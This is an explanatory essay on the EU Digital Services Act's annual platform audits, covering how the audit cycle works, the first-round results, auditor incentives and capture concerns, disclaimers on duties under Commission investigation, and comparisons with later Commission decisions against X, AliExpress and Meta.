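# Why the first Digital Services Act audits said so little, and whether frontier AI audits would do better

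## What is an audit under the Digital Services Act?

The Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, is the European Union's law on online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. It covers services of every size but puts extra duties on the biggest, including a yearly audit. Each of the biggest services must hire an outside organisation, at its own expense, to check whether the service complies with the law, and must then publish the result.

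The first audit reports came out at the end of 2024, and critics found them largely uninformative about the risks platforms pose to society. One explanation is that the fault lies with the auditors, whom the platforms choose and pay, and with their methods. A competing explanation is that the law's duties on risks to society may be too open-ended for anyone to audit against. The dispute also matters for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Auditors of these models might have something more definite to check, namely a capability threshold, which is a stated level of dangerous ability that triggers set safeguards or decisions.

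### Which services and which duties

The extra duties apply to services designated as "very large online platforms" or "very large online search engines" (very large platforms for short). The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, designates services that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The duties start four months after the Commission notifies the company. They end if the Commission withdraws the designation, as it did in May 2025 for Stripchat, a pornography site whose audience had fallen below the threshold.

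The European Commission's list of 6 November 2026 has 28 services with a designation in force, including Amazon's store, Google Maps, Wikipedia and the shopping app Temu. YouTube reports 416.6 million monthly users, while the pornography site XNXX has 45 million, the threshold for designation. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine on 31 August 2026, the same day as Reddit and Roblox. All three have until the end of December 2026 to comply, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). A newly designated service's first audit report is due within a year of that deadline, so ChatGPT's should be complete by about the end of 2027.

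Article 37 of the DSA requires the auditor to check the platform's compliance with every obligation in Chapter III of the law and with any promises it has made under codes of conduct or crisis protocols. The duties in Chapter III vary, and some are narrow enough for an auditor to check by direct inspection. For example, Article 16(4) requires the platform to send a confirmation of receipt without undue delay when someone reports illegal content and leaves contact details. Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* reports that in Facebook's first audit, the accounting firm EY inspected a submission through the reporting tool and found that a receipt had gone out automatically.

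Other duties need some interpretation before an auditor can check them. Article 23 concerns users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content, so someone has to decide how often counts as frequent. The systemic risk duties in Articles 34 and 35 need the most interpretation. They require a platform to assess the risks its service poses to society, from illegal content to effects on elections and children, and to take effective measures against them.

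### One audit cycle

The cycle begins when the platform writes a risk assessment, which it must do at least once a year and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks. It must keep the supporting documents for at least three years. The auditor later judges this self-assessment as part of every DSA audit.

Next the platform selects an auditor. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), known as the Delegated Regulation, supplements the DSA with detailed rules for this step and the later ones. The platform and auditor sign a written agreement that lists the duties to audit, the timetable, the contact points for data requests and a procedure for settling disputes. The agreement goes into an annex of the audit report. The platform's compliance officers organise its side of the audit. The DSA requires their unit to be independent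 of the business operations, and its head reports directly to top management.

Before the auditor carries out any procedure, the platform must describe its internal controls, which are the checks it runs on its own compliance. It also hands over its benchmarks, the measures it uses to define compliance with each duty. Facebook's benchmark for handling a user's complaint "without undue delay", for example, is 72 hours. The platform adds any analysis of where compliance might fail and explains the relevant algorithms and how they interact. The auditor can then ask for more at any time, including personal data, interviews with staff and access to test environments. The platform has to cooperate and must not hamper or unduly influence the work.

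The auditor then plans its methods, gathers evidence and fills in the Commission's report template. It sends the finished report to the platform first. If the overall result is not positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timeframe, and the platform has one month to adopt an audit implementation report setting out what it will do.

Under Article 37, a platform must take "due account" of the audit's recommendations, but it may decline to follow one if it gives its reasons and describes any alternative measures it has taken. This is a weaker requirement than *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) describes when it says that a negative result "necessitates immediate corrective actions". The article also sets no penalty for a negative result. A fine requires a separate decision by the Commission.

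Finally, the platform sends the documents to the Commission and its national regulator, and publishes them within three months of receiving the audit report. They include the risk assessment, the measures taken against the risks, the audit report and the implementation report. The platform may cut material from the published version that it considers confidential, or that could weaken its security or harm users. The regulators still get the complete version, with a statement of reasons for the cuts. The published reports that critics call empty may therefore contain less than the Commission's copies.

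The Commission designated YouTube on 25 April 2023, and the extra duties applied from late August. Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024) covers the period from 28 August 2023 to 31 May 2024. EY, the auditor, had until late August 2024 to complete the report, because the rules allow a year from the start of the first audited period. Google then had up to three months to publish it. This timetable is why the first group of designated platforms all released their reports towards the end of 2024.

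### Who may be an auditor

The platform chooses its own auditor, which must meet the conditions on independence and expertise in Article 37(3). The DSA does not assign audits to a public body or to a list of approved firms.

On independence, the general rule is that the auditor must have no conflict of interest with the platform or with any legal person connected to it. Three specific bans follow:

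- The auditor may not have sold the platform non-audit services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit began, and it must commit to selling none in the 12 months after the audit ends.
- It may not have done the platform's DSA audits for more than ten consecutive years.
- Its fee may not depend on the result.

The Delegated Regulation's examples of non-audit services covered by the ban include advice on internal controls, staff training, software development and subcontracted content moderation. Even a one-off outside test of how well a moderation system performs can count. The ban does not cover financial auditing, so a firm that audits a company's accounts can also audit its compliance with the DSA. An auditor can also return each year until the ten-year limit. Each audit checks whether the platform met its duties in the previous year's audit, so a returning firm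 examines an exercise in which it took part. The Delegated Regulation requires such a firm to explain in its report what steps it took to stay objective.

The auditor needs technical competence and a proven record in risk management. It also needs proven objectivity and professional ethics, based in particular on codes of practice or appropriate standards. Few organisations know accounting-style assurance, recommendation algorithms and fundamental rights equally well, so the Commission lets several organisations form a consortium or a lead auditor subcontract. Every member must pass the independence test, but the group can meet the expertise test jointly.

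The platform verifies all of this before it signs. In the first round, most platforms hired Big Four accounting firms. Of eight social media platforms, Holznagel counts five that hired EY (Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat), one that hired KPMG (TikTok) and one that hired Deloitte (LinkedIn). The eighth, X, hired FTI Consulting, which is not one of the Big Four.

### Conclusions, opinions and disclaimers

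A DSA audit report contains two layers of judgement. The lower layer has one audit conclusion for each duty, and each conclusion can take one of three forms.

"Positive" means the auditor concludes that the platform complied. "Positive with comments" also means that it complied, but the auditor has remarks on the platform's benchmarks or suggests improvements that would not change the finding. People easily misread this as a partial fail. "Negative" means that the platform did not comply. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports, for example, that FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors in 2026 for the second year in a row. The audit report must also record when a platform broke a duty for only part of the year.

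The upper layer is the audit opinion, a single verdict on whether the platform met its obligations under the DSA. Each code of conduct or crisis protocol gets a separate opinion. The opinion is negative if any conclusion is negative. If none is negative but at least one is "positive with comments", the opinion is also "positive with comments". It is "positive" only if every conclusion is "positive".

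Under this rule, a platform that failed one minor paperwork duty gets the same negative overall opinion as a platform that failed twenty serious obligations. Anyone who wants to know how a platform handles risks to society has to read the individual conclusions on Articles 34 and 35 and the reasoning behind them.

Sometimes the auditor reaches no conclusion, which accountants call a disclaimer. This is not one of the DSA's three grades, but the law requires an auditor that could not audit some element, or could not form an opinion, to explain the circumstances and the reasons. In Facebook's first audit, EY issued disclaimers for duties that the Commission was already investigating, writing that it had "not been able to obtain sufficient appropriate evidence" on them.

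### Reasonable assurance and ISAE 3000

The auditor needs "reasonable assurance" for every conclusion and opinion. The Delegated Regulation defines this as a high but not absolute level of confidence, based on sufficient and appropriate evidence. The term comes from accounting, where the lower alternative is "limited assurance". With limited assurance, an accountant does less work and typically reports only that they found nothing to suggest a problem. A DSA auditor must state whether the platform complied.

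To get there the auditor begins by estimating its own chance of being wrong, duty by duty. The Delegated Regulation calls this the audit risk and has the auditor consider three sources of it:

- Inherent risk is the chance of non-compliance that comes with the type of service and the type of duty. A marketplace is more exposed to illegal goods than a search engine is.
- Control risk is the chance that the platform's own checks fail to catch an error or omission in what it reports.
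- Detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses the error as well.

An auditor can't do much about the first two. If they look high, it has to lower the third by gathering more evidence, taking larger samples or testing the platform's systems.

In the memorandum accompanying the Delegated Regulation, the European Commission (2023) reported that the parties it consulted unanimously proposed reasonable assurance. Forty-four organisations and individuals also commented on the draft. Some auditors and platforms warned that reasonable assurance would be hard to reach in a first audit, and they preferred overall opinions to a detailed conclusion on each duty. Civil society groups argued that the audits needed this detail to be useful. The Commission kept both reasonable assurance and the duty-by-duty conclusions.

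The Delegated Regulation left open which professional standard auditors should follow. In the report template, they only have to name any auditing standards they applied. Accounting firms already had a standard they could use, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which governs assurance work on anything other than past financial information. South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, adopted it in a notice, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2014), that describes it as the overarching standard for engagements that have no specific standard of their own. The audit firm Forvis Mazars asked the Commission to write ISAE 3000 into the Delegated Regulation so that auditors would take consistent approaches, and also asked for definitions of the DSA's requirements and thresholds. The Commission didn't name the standard.

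The second half of that request matters more for what came later. A general assurance standard covers how an accountant should plan, gather evidence and report, but not what a video platform owes to teenagers or voters. For that, the auditor needs another source of audit criteria, the standards against which it judges compliance.

YouTube's report follows the accounting format. It opens with a statement by Google's management on YouTube's compliance, followed by management's determinations for the individual provisions and then the "Assurance Report of Independent Accountants."

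### What the Commission expected from audits

The European Commission intended the published reports to bring a "step-change in the transparency and accountability" of the platforms and to help the public compare them, which is why all the reports have to use the same template. It also wanted auditors to build the expertise to assess the societal implications of algorithms as well as their technical performance.

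The first recital of the Delegated Regulation gives auditors a special role in assessing compliance "early on", but it describes audits as only "one among several sources of information and analysis" for regulators. The Commission can also demand data from platforms directly and open its own investigations, and approved researchers can get data too. By November 2026 the Commission had fined X €120 million, Temu €200 million and AliExpress €550 million under the DSA. A weak audit therefore matters less to the Commission than to outsiders, who cannot demand the evidence themselves.

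There have been three rounds of audits so far. Nineteen companies published first-round reports at the end of 2024. The second round followed in 2025, and KPMG, one of the auditors, compared the reports on 21 platforms and two search engines. Audits have also spread beyond the DSA's own text. Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026), all of KPMG, describe annual audits under codes of conduct on subjects such as hate speech and disinformation. When Scott and Jahangir surveyed the third round on 1 December 2026, some of that year's documents were not yet public.

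## What did the 2024 audits conclude, and how much did they tell readers?

Five firms audited the 17 platforms and two search engines in the first round, and EY alone took on more than half of them.

| Auditor | Services |
|---|---|
| EY | Apple's App Store, Facebook, Google Maps, Google Play, Google Search, Google Shopping, Instagram, Pinterest, Snapchat, YouTube |
| Deloitte | Bing, Booking.com, LinkedIn, Zalando |
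| KPMG | AliExpress, Amazon's store, TikTok |
| FTI Consulting | X |
| Holistic AI | Wikipedia |

Seven of EY's ten services belong to just two companies, Google and Meta.

The reports total almost 3,000 pages, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*. The shortest has 109 pages and the longest, on X, has 350. Holznagel still found them easy to read because so much of the text repeats.

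Auditors work through the law by sub-article, such as Article 16(4). Deloitte counts 178 sub-articles, but many don't apply to a given service, and some place duties only on regulators. On average, 109 fell outside the audit, leaving about 69 duties per service.

### Why most conclusions were favourable and most opinions negative

According to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), 72% of first-round conclusions on individual duties were positive, 17% were positive with comments and 11% were negative. Yet 84% of the overall opinions were negative.

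Both figures can be true because one negative conclusion is enough to make the whole opinion negative. With 69 duties and a negative rate of 11%, a service would receive seven or eight negative conclusions on average. Even if only 2% of conclusions were negative and these were spread at random, about three services in four would have at least one. The overall opinion therefore shows only whether a service had any negative conclusions, and almost every service did.

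The duty-level percentages add up to 100 without any disclaimers, so KPMG must have left out the many duties on which an auditor reached no conclusion. KPMG's earlier survey, *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025), found multiple disclaimers at nine of the 19 services.

KPMG's publications also seem inconsistent about the overall opinions. The percentages in the 2026 survey fit 16 negative opinions, one that was positive with comments (Wikipedia's) and two services with no opinion. But *From regulation to reality*, an article by KPMG staff in Compact, counts 18 "negative" reports out of 19. The likely explanation is that auditors found at least one breach at every service except Wikipedia, which makes 18, but declined to give an overall opinion on two of them. The article's 18 also combines two grades from accounting that both count as negative under the DSA. An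 "adverse" opinion means the company failed as a whole, and a "qualified" one means it passed except on stated points.

A smaller discrepancy remains in the 2025 survey. One page counts two overall disclaimers, while another lists AliExpress, Facebook and Instagram as having received an overall disclaimer or no opinion. The second page uses the phrase "(Negative) Disclaimer of Opinion", so one of the three reports may have combined a negative opinion with a disclaimer, and KPMG may have counted it among the 16. Separately, a KPMG web page with takeaways from the "2024 DSA Audit Reports" gives overall opinions from the second round rather than the first; 19 of those 23 opinions were negative.

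### Which duties the platforms failed

Failure rates varied a lot between duties. KPMG's 2026 survey gives first-round figures for many of them, including these:

| Duty | Negative conclusions |
|---|---|
| Handle reports of illegal content promptly, carefully and objectively (Article 16(6)) | 36% |
| Publish figures on disputes and account suspensions (Article 24(1)) | 36% |
| Publish a yearly report on content moderation (Article 15(1)) | 31% |
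| Publish details of moderation staff and accuracy by language (Article 42(2)) | 31% |
| Give users reasons for restricting their content or accounts (Article 17(1)) | 26% |
| Avoid deceptive or manipulative design (Article 25(1)) | about 26% |
| Tell people who report content what the platform decided (Article 16(5)) | 15% |
| Protect the privacy, safety and security of minors (Article 28(1)) | 10% |
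| Give priority to reports from trusted flaggers (Article 22(1)) | 0% |

The survey's figures for single duties call for some caution. For Article 39, which requires a public archive of advertisements, it gives the share of negative conclusions in the first round as roughly 63% in one sentence and 22% in another. The 63% may cover the whole article and the 22% only part of it, but KPMG doesn't explain the difference.

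Several of the worst results concern transparency reports, which list figures that an auditor can compare with the platform's own records. Even so, *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), a study of all 19 audit reports, found "significant challenges" in how auditors verified platforms' transparency practices.

KPMG found that social media platforms generally did worse than marketplaces, search engines and other services. Its 2025 survey also lists the recurring reasons for negative conclusions. Some conclusions rested on samples of real cases in which auditors found that staff had handled notices late or had not followed procedure, which shows how the platform treated its users. Others rested on missing internal controls, incomplete records or new processes that did not yet work properly. These are weaker evidence of harm, since a platform can treat people correctly and document it badly.

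Auditors gave half of the services a "positive with comments" rating for their systemic risk assessments under Article 34. The comments were mainly about the lack of a formal assessment process, with training, controls and written procedures. Readers could not learn from them whether a platform's recommendations were harming teenagers or distorting an election.

### What makes an audit informative

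A positive audit conclusion is evidence that a platform complied with a duty only if the auditor would have concluded otherwise had the platform not complied. This is true however many pages of procedures the report includes.

In an invented example, 100 platforms comply with a duty and 100 do not. A lenient auditor gives a positive conclusion to 95 of the compliant platforms and 85 of the non-compliant ones, so 95 of its 180 positive conclusions are correct. A positive conclusion from this auditor raises the chance that a platform complies from 50% to only about 53%.

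A more discriminating auditor gives a positive to 90 of the compliant platforms and 20 of the non-compliant ones. Since 90 of its 110 positives are correct, a positive raises the probability that a platform is compliant to about 82%. This auditor wrongly fails ten compliant platforms, compared with five for the lenient auditor, but its positives are more informative because it passes fewer non-compliant platforms.

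The general formula is Bayes' rule. Let *p* be the reader's initial estimate that a platform complies, *c* the share of compliant platforms that get a positive, and *n* the share of non-compliant platforms that get one. After a positive, the estimate becomes

*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*n*).

If *c* and *n* are equal, the result is *p*, and the reader is back at the starting point.

A lenient auditor's negative conclusions can still be informative. In the example, the auditor gives 20 negatives, 15 of them to platforms that are in breach, so a platform that receives a negative has a 75% chance of being in breach. By the same logic, the 11% of first-round conclusions that were negative could be useful even if auditors gave positives too freely.

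The pass rate alone can't show whether the audits distinguished compliant platforms from noncompliant ones. The lenient auditor in the example passes 90% of platforms when only half comply. The discriminating auditor would pass nearly as many, about 87%, if 95% of platforms complied. In the actual first round, 89% of conclusions were positive or positive with comments, a result that either kind of auditor could have produced.

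Some first-round positives, however, were almost inevitable because nothing had happened yet for the auditor to test. X's *Independent Audit* (2024), by FTI Consulting, has several. Trusted flaggers are organisations whose official status gives their reports of illegal content priority. Under Article 22(6), a platform must tell the regulator if a trusted flagger submits many inaccurate reports. FTI wrote that there was "no evidence to confirm compliance" because no trusted flaggers had been designated yet, but it marked the duty positive. It also gave a positive on the duty to open data to researchers vetted by regulators, although no regulator had made a request.

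FTI could at least read X's written procedures. In one case it found that they left out a legal requirement, and X corrected them. But a written procedure is weak evidence of what a platform will do when trusted flaggers send reports. KPMG found that the share of negative conclusions on giving trusted flaggers priority rose from 0% in the first round to 23% in the second.

### How the audits compare with the Commission's later findings

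The European Commission has since investigated the same platforms itself, which provides an outside check on the audits for a few duties. The weight of its findings depends on how far a case has gone. A preliminary finding is a charge, and the company may examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act* describes. The company can also offer changes that the Commission makes binding, a kind of settlement that avoids a fine. Only a final decision establishes a breach, and the company can still challenge it in court.

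By early December 2026 the Commission had issued final decisions against two services from the first round, X and AliExpress. (It has also fined Temu, which joined the audit scheme later.)

The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025. *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) lists three breaches. FTI had reached a conclusion on each of the duties involved in its audit covering August 2023 to August 2024.

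| Duty | FTI's conclusion, 2024 | Commission's final decision, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No deceptive design (Article 25(1)) | Negative | Breach |
| Public archive of advertisements (Article 39) | Positive on one paragraph, positive with comments on two | Breach |
| Researchers' access to public data (Article 40(12)) | Positive | Breach |

FTI agreed with the Commission on one duty out of three, and even there the two objected to different things. The Commission objected to the blue checkmark, which X sold without meaningful identity checks although users took it as a sign that an account was authentic. In its summary of findings, FTI criticises X for having no established process to identify manipulative designs but does not mention the checkmark, so a reader would not have learned that a prominent feature of the service was misleading people.

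FTI and the Commission contradicted each other on the advertising archive. FTI wrote that the archive contained the required information, including the content of each advertisement and who paid for it. The Commission found that the archive lacked clear information on both. FTI had noticed that the archive was awkward to search but only suggested improving it, while the Commission treated barriers to access as part of the breach.

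A lack of warning doesn't easily explain what FTI missed. The Commission announced its preliminary findings in all three areas on 12 July 2024, according to Slaughter and May's *European Commission finds X in breach of the DSA*, and FTI finished its audit about six weeks later. Scott (2024), in *5 Things to Know about the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*, pointed out the contradiction over researchers' access soon after the report came out.

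FTI was also one of the tougher auditors. It gave X negative conclusions on parts of the systemic risk duties that the Commission was still investigating. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (2025) describes this as a break with the practice that EY, Deloitte and KPMG were trying to establish. Those conclusions may turn out to be right, but the 2025 decision did not cover them. In January 2026 the Commission extended its investigation of X's recommendation systems and opened another into the AI tool Grok.

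The European Commission fined AliExpress €550 million on 20 July 2026 for breaching the systemic risk duties themselves. According to the Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), the marketplace failed to properly assess the risk of illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products or take effective measures against it. The decision draws on AliExpress's risk assessments from 2023 and 2024, and the breaches lasted until at least June 2025, so the case overlaps with the first audit. DW reports that AliExpress plans to appeal.

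The AliExpress audit can't be judged right or wrong, because KPMG, the auditor, very probably gave no conclusion on the duties for which the Commission later fined the company. The Commission's investigation, opened in March 2024, covered risk assessment and mitigation, and KPMG reports in its survey that every platform under investigation had disclaimers on individual duties. KPMG also lists AliExpress among the three services with an overall disclaimer or no opinion.

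The decision shows what an informative audit might have contained. According to the findings described in PPC Land's *EU fines AliExpress 550 million euros over unsafe product failures* (2026), AliExpress had not properly considered whether it had enough moderators for the number of listings. The company judged its moderation by a single indicator that did not measure how well the system kept illegal products off the site. Some products stayed online for weeks after AliExpress had detected them, and shops it had penalised for illegal goods stayed open.

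The Commission ran its own tests and found that AliExpress had recommended or advertised many illegal products before removing them. An auditor could have asked for access to run similar tests.

**Meta.** The Commission has made several findings against Facebook and Instagram, all preliminary. In October 2025 it found that both services made it too hard for researchers to get public data, and for users to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Meta has since settled the parts on reporting and appeals by promising changes, which the Commission made binding on 30 November 2026 (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*).

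Other findings concern the risk duties. The Commission called Meta's assessment of the risks to children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary", as Sarah K (2026) notes in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a post for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate. In July 2026 the Commission objected to features such as infinite scrolling and autoplay. On 3 December it added scam advertisements to its objections, which it says have produced billions of impressions in the EU.

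The scam case covers the period of the first audit. According to Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission found that Meta's first four annual risk assessments all identified the risk and that it remained largely unchanged. But the case comes from an investigation the Commission opened in April 2024, during the audited period. EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Meta's duties because they were under investigation, so it probably gave no positive conclusion on scam advertisements that the Commission's finding could contradict.

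The Commission has no final decision on TikTok either. In May 2025 it reached a preliminary finding on TikTok's advertising archive. That case ended in December with binding commitments from TikTok to show advertisements in full, including their links, and to update the archive within 24 hours. The Commission reached further preliminary findings on researchers' access in October 2025 and on addictive design in 2026. None of this establishes that KPMG, TikTok's auditor, passed a platform that was breaking the law.

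The comparison therefore covers only three duties at one platform, whose auditor was from outside the Big Four. That is far too little to estimate how often auditors passed non-compliant platforms. The sample is also one-sided, because the Commission investigates where it already suspects a breach. Its decisions can show that a positive audit opinion was wrong, but not how many of the other positive opinions were right.

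For the Big Four there is almost nothing to compare, in large part because an auditor that disclaims a conclusion can't be proved wrong. The disclaimers also left readers with no answer about the duties under investigation, where they had most reason to want one because a breach is most likely.

### What the first round did reveal

The Commission was publicly satisfied with the audits. Bertuzzi (2024), in *Facebook, TikTok, YouTube were diligently audited under EU digital rulebook, official says*, quotes an official as saying that auditors had worked "diligently" and that the round was by and large a success. The official added that many companies were already correcting themselves, though the Commission was watching for problems in the audit market. The remarks date from 7 November 2024, a few weeks before most reports became public. The official may also have been judging the full versions,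 which outside critics can't see.

In a statement published with the reports, Meta stressed that it was found fully compliant with over 90% of the 54 duties that received a conclusion, and that none received an "adverse" conclusion. Its audit team of more than 40 people spent over 20,000 hours on the process.

The percentage is correct, but it leaves out the 14 duties on which EY reached no conclusion. With those included, EY found full compliance on about 72% of the duties. "Adverse" is an accounting term. EY made five "except for" findings, each meaning that Meta had not fully met a requirement. Negative is the mildest grade the DSA allows for that.

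Those five findings do contain specific facts. Until April 2024, Meta's public ad archive did not explain why the company had taken some ads down. Until February 2024, Facebook Dating offered no way to turn off recommendations based on a person's activity on Meta's apps. The other three findings concerned missing information in transparency reports.

Scott found similar details in other audits. TikTok had not clearly explained how users could change its recommendations. Apple had been slow to remove apps that failed its verification process and had approved some developers who had not supplied the information the law requires. All the companies agreed to fix the problems. Scott judged the audits more useful than the platforms' own risk assessments, which added little to policies already on their websites, but found no "smoking gun" in either.

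FTI's report on X goes further in places. FTI found that the compliance team had trouble asserting its authority inside the company, and that X appeared to apply its rules differently to verified accounts and accounts with large followings. It also found that X finished its first risk assessment after the legal deadline. FTI still gave X "positive with comments" on the general duty to assess risks, so a reader who looked only at the grade would have missed the delay.

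The report also shows how hard the grades can be to use. Its table of conclusions repeats the text of Article 16(4), on confirming receipt of a notice, in two consecutive rows, the first marked negative and the second positive. The first row was apparently meant to show Article 16(3), but a reader has to know the law to work that out.

The audits also made the platforms' benchmarks public, so people outside the companies and their regulators could compare them for the first time. Deloitte found that platforms had interpreted the same legal terms differently, which led to significant variation in some benchmarks.

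## What in auditors' incentives and methods could produce weak audits?

A platform chooses its auditor, pays it and can replace it a year later, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid conflict. The auditor also has reason to fear that the European Commission will later reach the opposite conclusion on the same duty. Most of the auditors are accounting firms, which brought with them the contracts, methods and cautious wording of financial audits. If these incentives and methods explain the weak audits, the first reports should contain places where an auditor could have made a judgement but chose not to.

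### The platform as client

Platforms choose their own auditors, so a platform that dislikes a report can hire someone else next time. Verfassungsblog's *Auditing Platforms under the Digital Services Act* points out that lawmakers could have had an independent body pick the auditors.

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of €1 million (an invented figure) on each yearly audit of a platform. It has just finished the first audit and expects to keep the client for the nine more years the law allows. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the client by 20 percentage points, it costs the auditor an expected €1.8 million. With one year left, the same report would cost it €0.2 million. The pressure to be lenient is therefore strongest in the early rounds, when auditors are also setting precedents for later ones.

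While the DSA was still a proposal, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2021) warned in *Taming the Few* that very large platforms could use their market power against their auditors, so that risks to society would stay hidden or look smaller than they were. They called this "audit capture". EY, for example, could lose several audits at once in a dispute with Google or Meta.

In 2023 the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch warned of "audit-washing", in which audits rely on methods and standards that the parties adopted for themselves. It favours "adversarial" audits by outsiders who have no contract with the platform, the kind it carries out itself.

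A third warning came in June 2024, a few months before the first reports. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) noted that the exemption for firms that audit a platform's accounts was missing from the draft Delegated Regulation and that the Commission added it to the final version. They doubted that such a firm, which could also lose its financial audit contract, would readily publish a negative report on Google's or Meta's recommendation systems. Zornetta later found that many of the accounting firms had earlier business relationships with the platforms they audited.

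Most overall opinions in the first round were negative, including EY's on YouTube, which doesn't fit the simplest version of the capture theory, that platforms buy a clean result. But a negative opinion carries no penalty, and a platform can repair a faulty transparency report cheaply. A more careful version of the theory predicts that auditors will be strict about small faults and quiet about those that are expensive to fix, such as the design of a recommendation system. The first round fits that prediction, since X was the only service to receive any negative conclusion on the systemic risk duties, according to DSA Observatory. However, the same pattern would appear if those duties were too vague for auditors to fail anyone on.

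Of the 19 services that had published two rounds of reports by late 2025, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. X did so after a critical report, but AliExpress left KPMG, which had withheld judgement on AliExpress's risk duties. So at most one service may have dropped its auditor for being critical. The rarity of changes doesn't rule out pressure on auditors, though, since a client has no reason to leave an auditor that avoids offending it.

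Auditors also have a reason to be strict, because a firm known for going easy on one client may lose the trust of regulators and other clients. This incentive only works if outsiders can recognise a bad audit, which is difficult when the auditor barely describes what it did. Terzis and colleagues note that the EU's transparency rules for financial audit firms do not cover those firms' work on algorithms.

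Research on financial audits offers weak support for the capture theory. *Audit Mandates, Audit Firms, and Auditors* found that laws requiring audits increase the number of auditors but lower their average wages, which is consistent with unwilling buyers wanting low-quality audits. The effect came from smaller companies that hired smaller audit firms. Meta's first audit took more than 20,000 hours, so a lack of effort is unlikely to explain why it was uninformative.

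### Fear of contradiction

The DSA Observatory suggests that auditors also worry about liability, because a clear conclusion could contradict the Commission's later findings and expose the firm to a legal or professional challenge. This is an inference, since the firms do not give it as their reason, but the wording of their reports makes it plausible.

In its published report on YouTube, EY writes that the document is only for Google, the Commission and the national regulator, and that nobody else, including users of the service, should use it. Yet the DSA requires the platform to publish it. Clauses restricting use are common in assurance work, where they limit who can claim to have relied on the auditor's word. EY also warns that a different but equally acceptable benchmark could produce a materially different measurement, and that assessing systemic risks is "inherently judgmental".

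A disclaimer is a safe option for an auditor that fears contradiction, because a positive conclusion may turn out to be wrong and a negative one may anger the client.

### Disclaimers during Commission investigations

The largest group of disclaimers followed advice from the European Contact Group, a coalition of audit firms that includes EY, KPMG, Deloitte and BDO. In 2024 the coalition published a model DSA audit report and a paper on what to do when the Commission is investigating a platform. The coalition advised that, in many cases, auditors should give no conclusion on a duty the Commission was already investigating. In the first round, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok all received disclaimers on the systemic risk duties.

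Holznagel lists the articles on which EY gave no conclusion for Facebook and KPMG gave none for TikTok.

| Duty | Facebook (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|
| Explain content rules clearly in the terms and conditions (Article 14(1)) | Skipped | |
| Offer an easy way to report illegal content (Article 16(1)) | Skipped | |
| Tell people who report content what the platform decided (Article 16(5)) | Skipped | |
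| Handle reports promptly, carefully and objectively (Article 16(6)) | Skipped | |
| Give users reasons for restrictions (Article 17(1)) | Skipped | |
| Let users complain about moderation decisions (Article 20(1)) | Skipped | |
| Make the complaint system easy to use (Article 20(3)) | Skipped | |
| Send moderation decisions to the Commission's public database (Article 24(5)) | Skipped | |
| Avoid deceptive or manipulative design (Article 25(1)) | Skipped | |
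| Protect minors (Article 28(1)) | Skipped | Skipped |
| Assess systemic risks (Article 34(1)) | Skipped | Skipped |
| Consider how design, algorithms and advertising affect those risks (Article 34(2)) | Skipped | Skipped |
| Reduce systemic risks (Article 35(1)) | Skipped | Skipped |
| Keep a public archive of advertisements (Article 39(1)) | | Skipped |
| Give researchers access to public data (Article 40(12)) | Skipped | Skipped |

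The gaps for Facebook cover most of what a user would notice about content moderation. On both platforms, they also include the protection of children and nearly all of the systemic risk duties.

The firms argue that they lacked evidence. EY wrote that the Commission, having opened an investigation, might hold "potentially significant contrary evidence" on compliance that the auditor had not seen, and concluded that it therefore could not have enough evidence for an opinion. KPMG's survey of the reports similarly describes the investigations as circumstances outside the platforms' control that kept auditors from obtaining all the documents and understanding they needed.

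Holznagel argues that the law does not permit this. Article 37 tells the auditor to assess compliance and contains no explicit exception for duties under investigation. He considers three possible defences and rejects each:

- **Confidentiality.** The DSA lets a platform cut sensitive material from the public version of a report, which is no reason to leave a duty out of the audit.
- **Lack of cooperation.** An auditor might have an excuse if the platform had refused to help because of the investigation, but EY wrote that Meta cooperated fully and imposed no limits.
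- **Self-incrimination.** Companies have only a narrow right not to incriminate themselves, and the auditors did not invoke it.

The firms have a better legal argument in Article 37(5), which tells auditors to explain what they could not audit, so lawmakers evidently expected some gaps. Terzis and colleagues had called this provision an "exit clause" before the first reports came out, although they expected auditors to use it to avoid complex social questions. The disagreement is therefore about whether an auditor "could not" audit a duty merely because someone else might know more about it.

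That reading of the clause would excuse too much. An auditor never sees all the evidence, since researchers, journalists, former employees and national regulators may hold some of it. The Commission may also have gathered material for months before it formally opened a case, when the auditor would still have felt free to reach a conclusion.

An open investigation gives the auditor good reason to doubt what the platform tells it. But under the European Commission's Delegated Regulation, an auditor with reasonable doubts should adjust its methods, which would normally mean doing more work on the duty.

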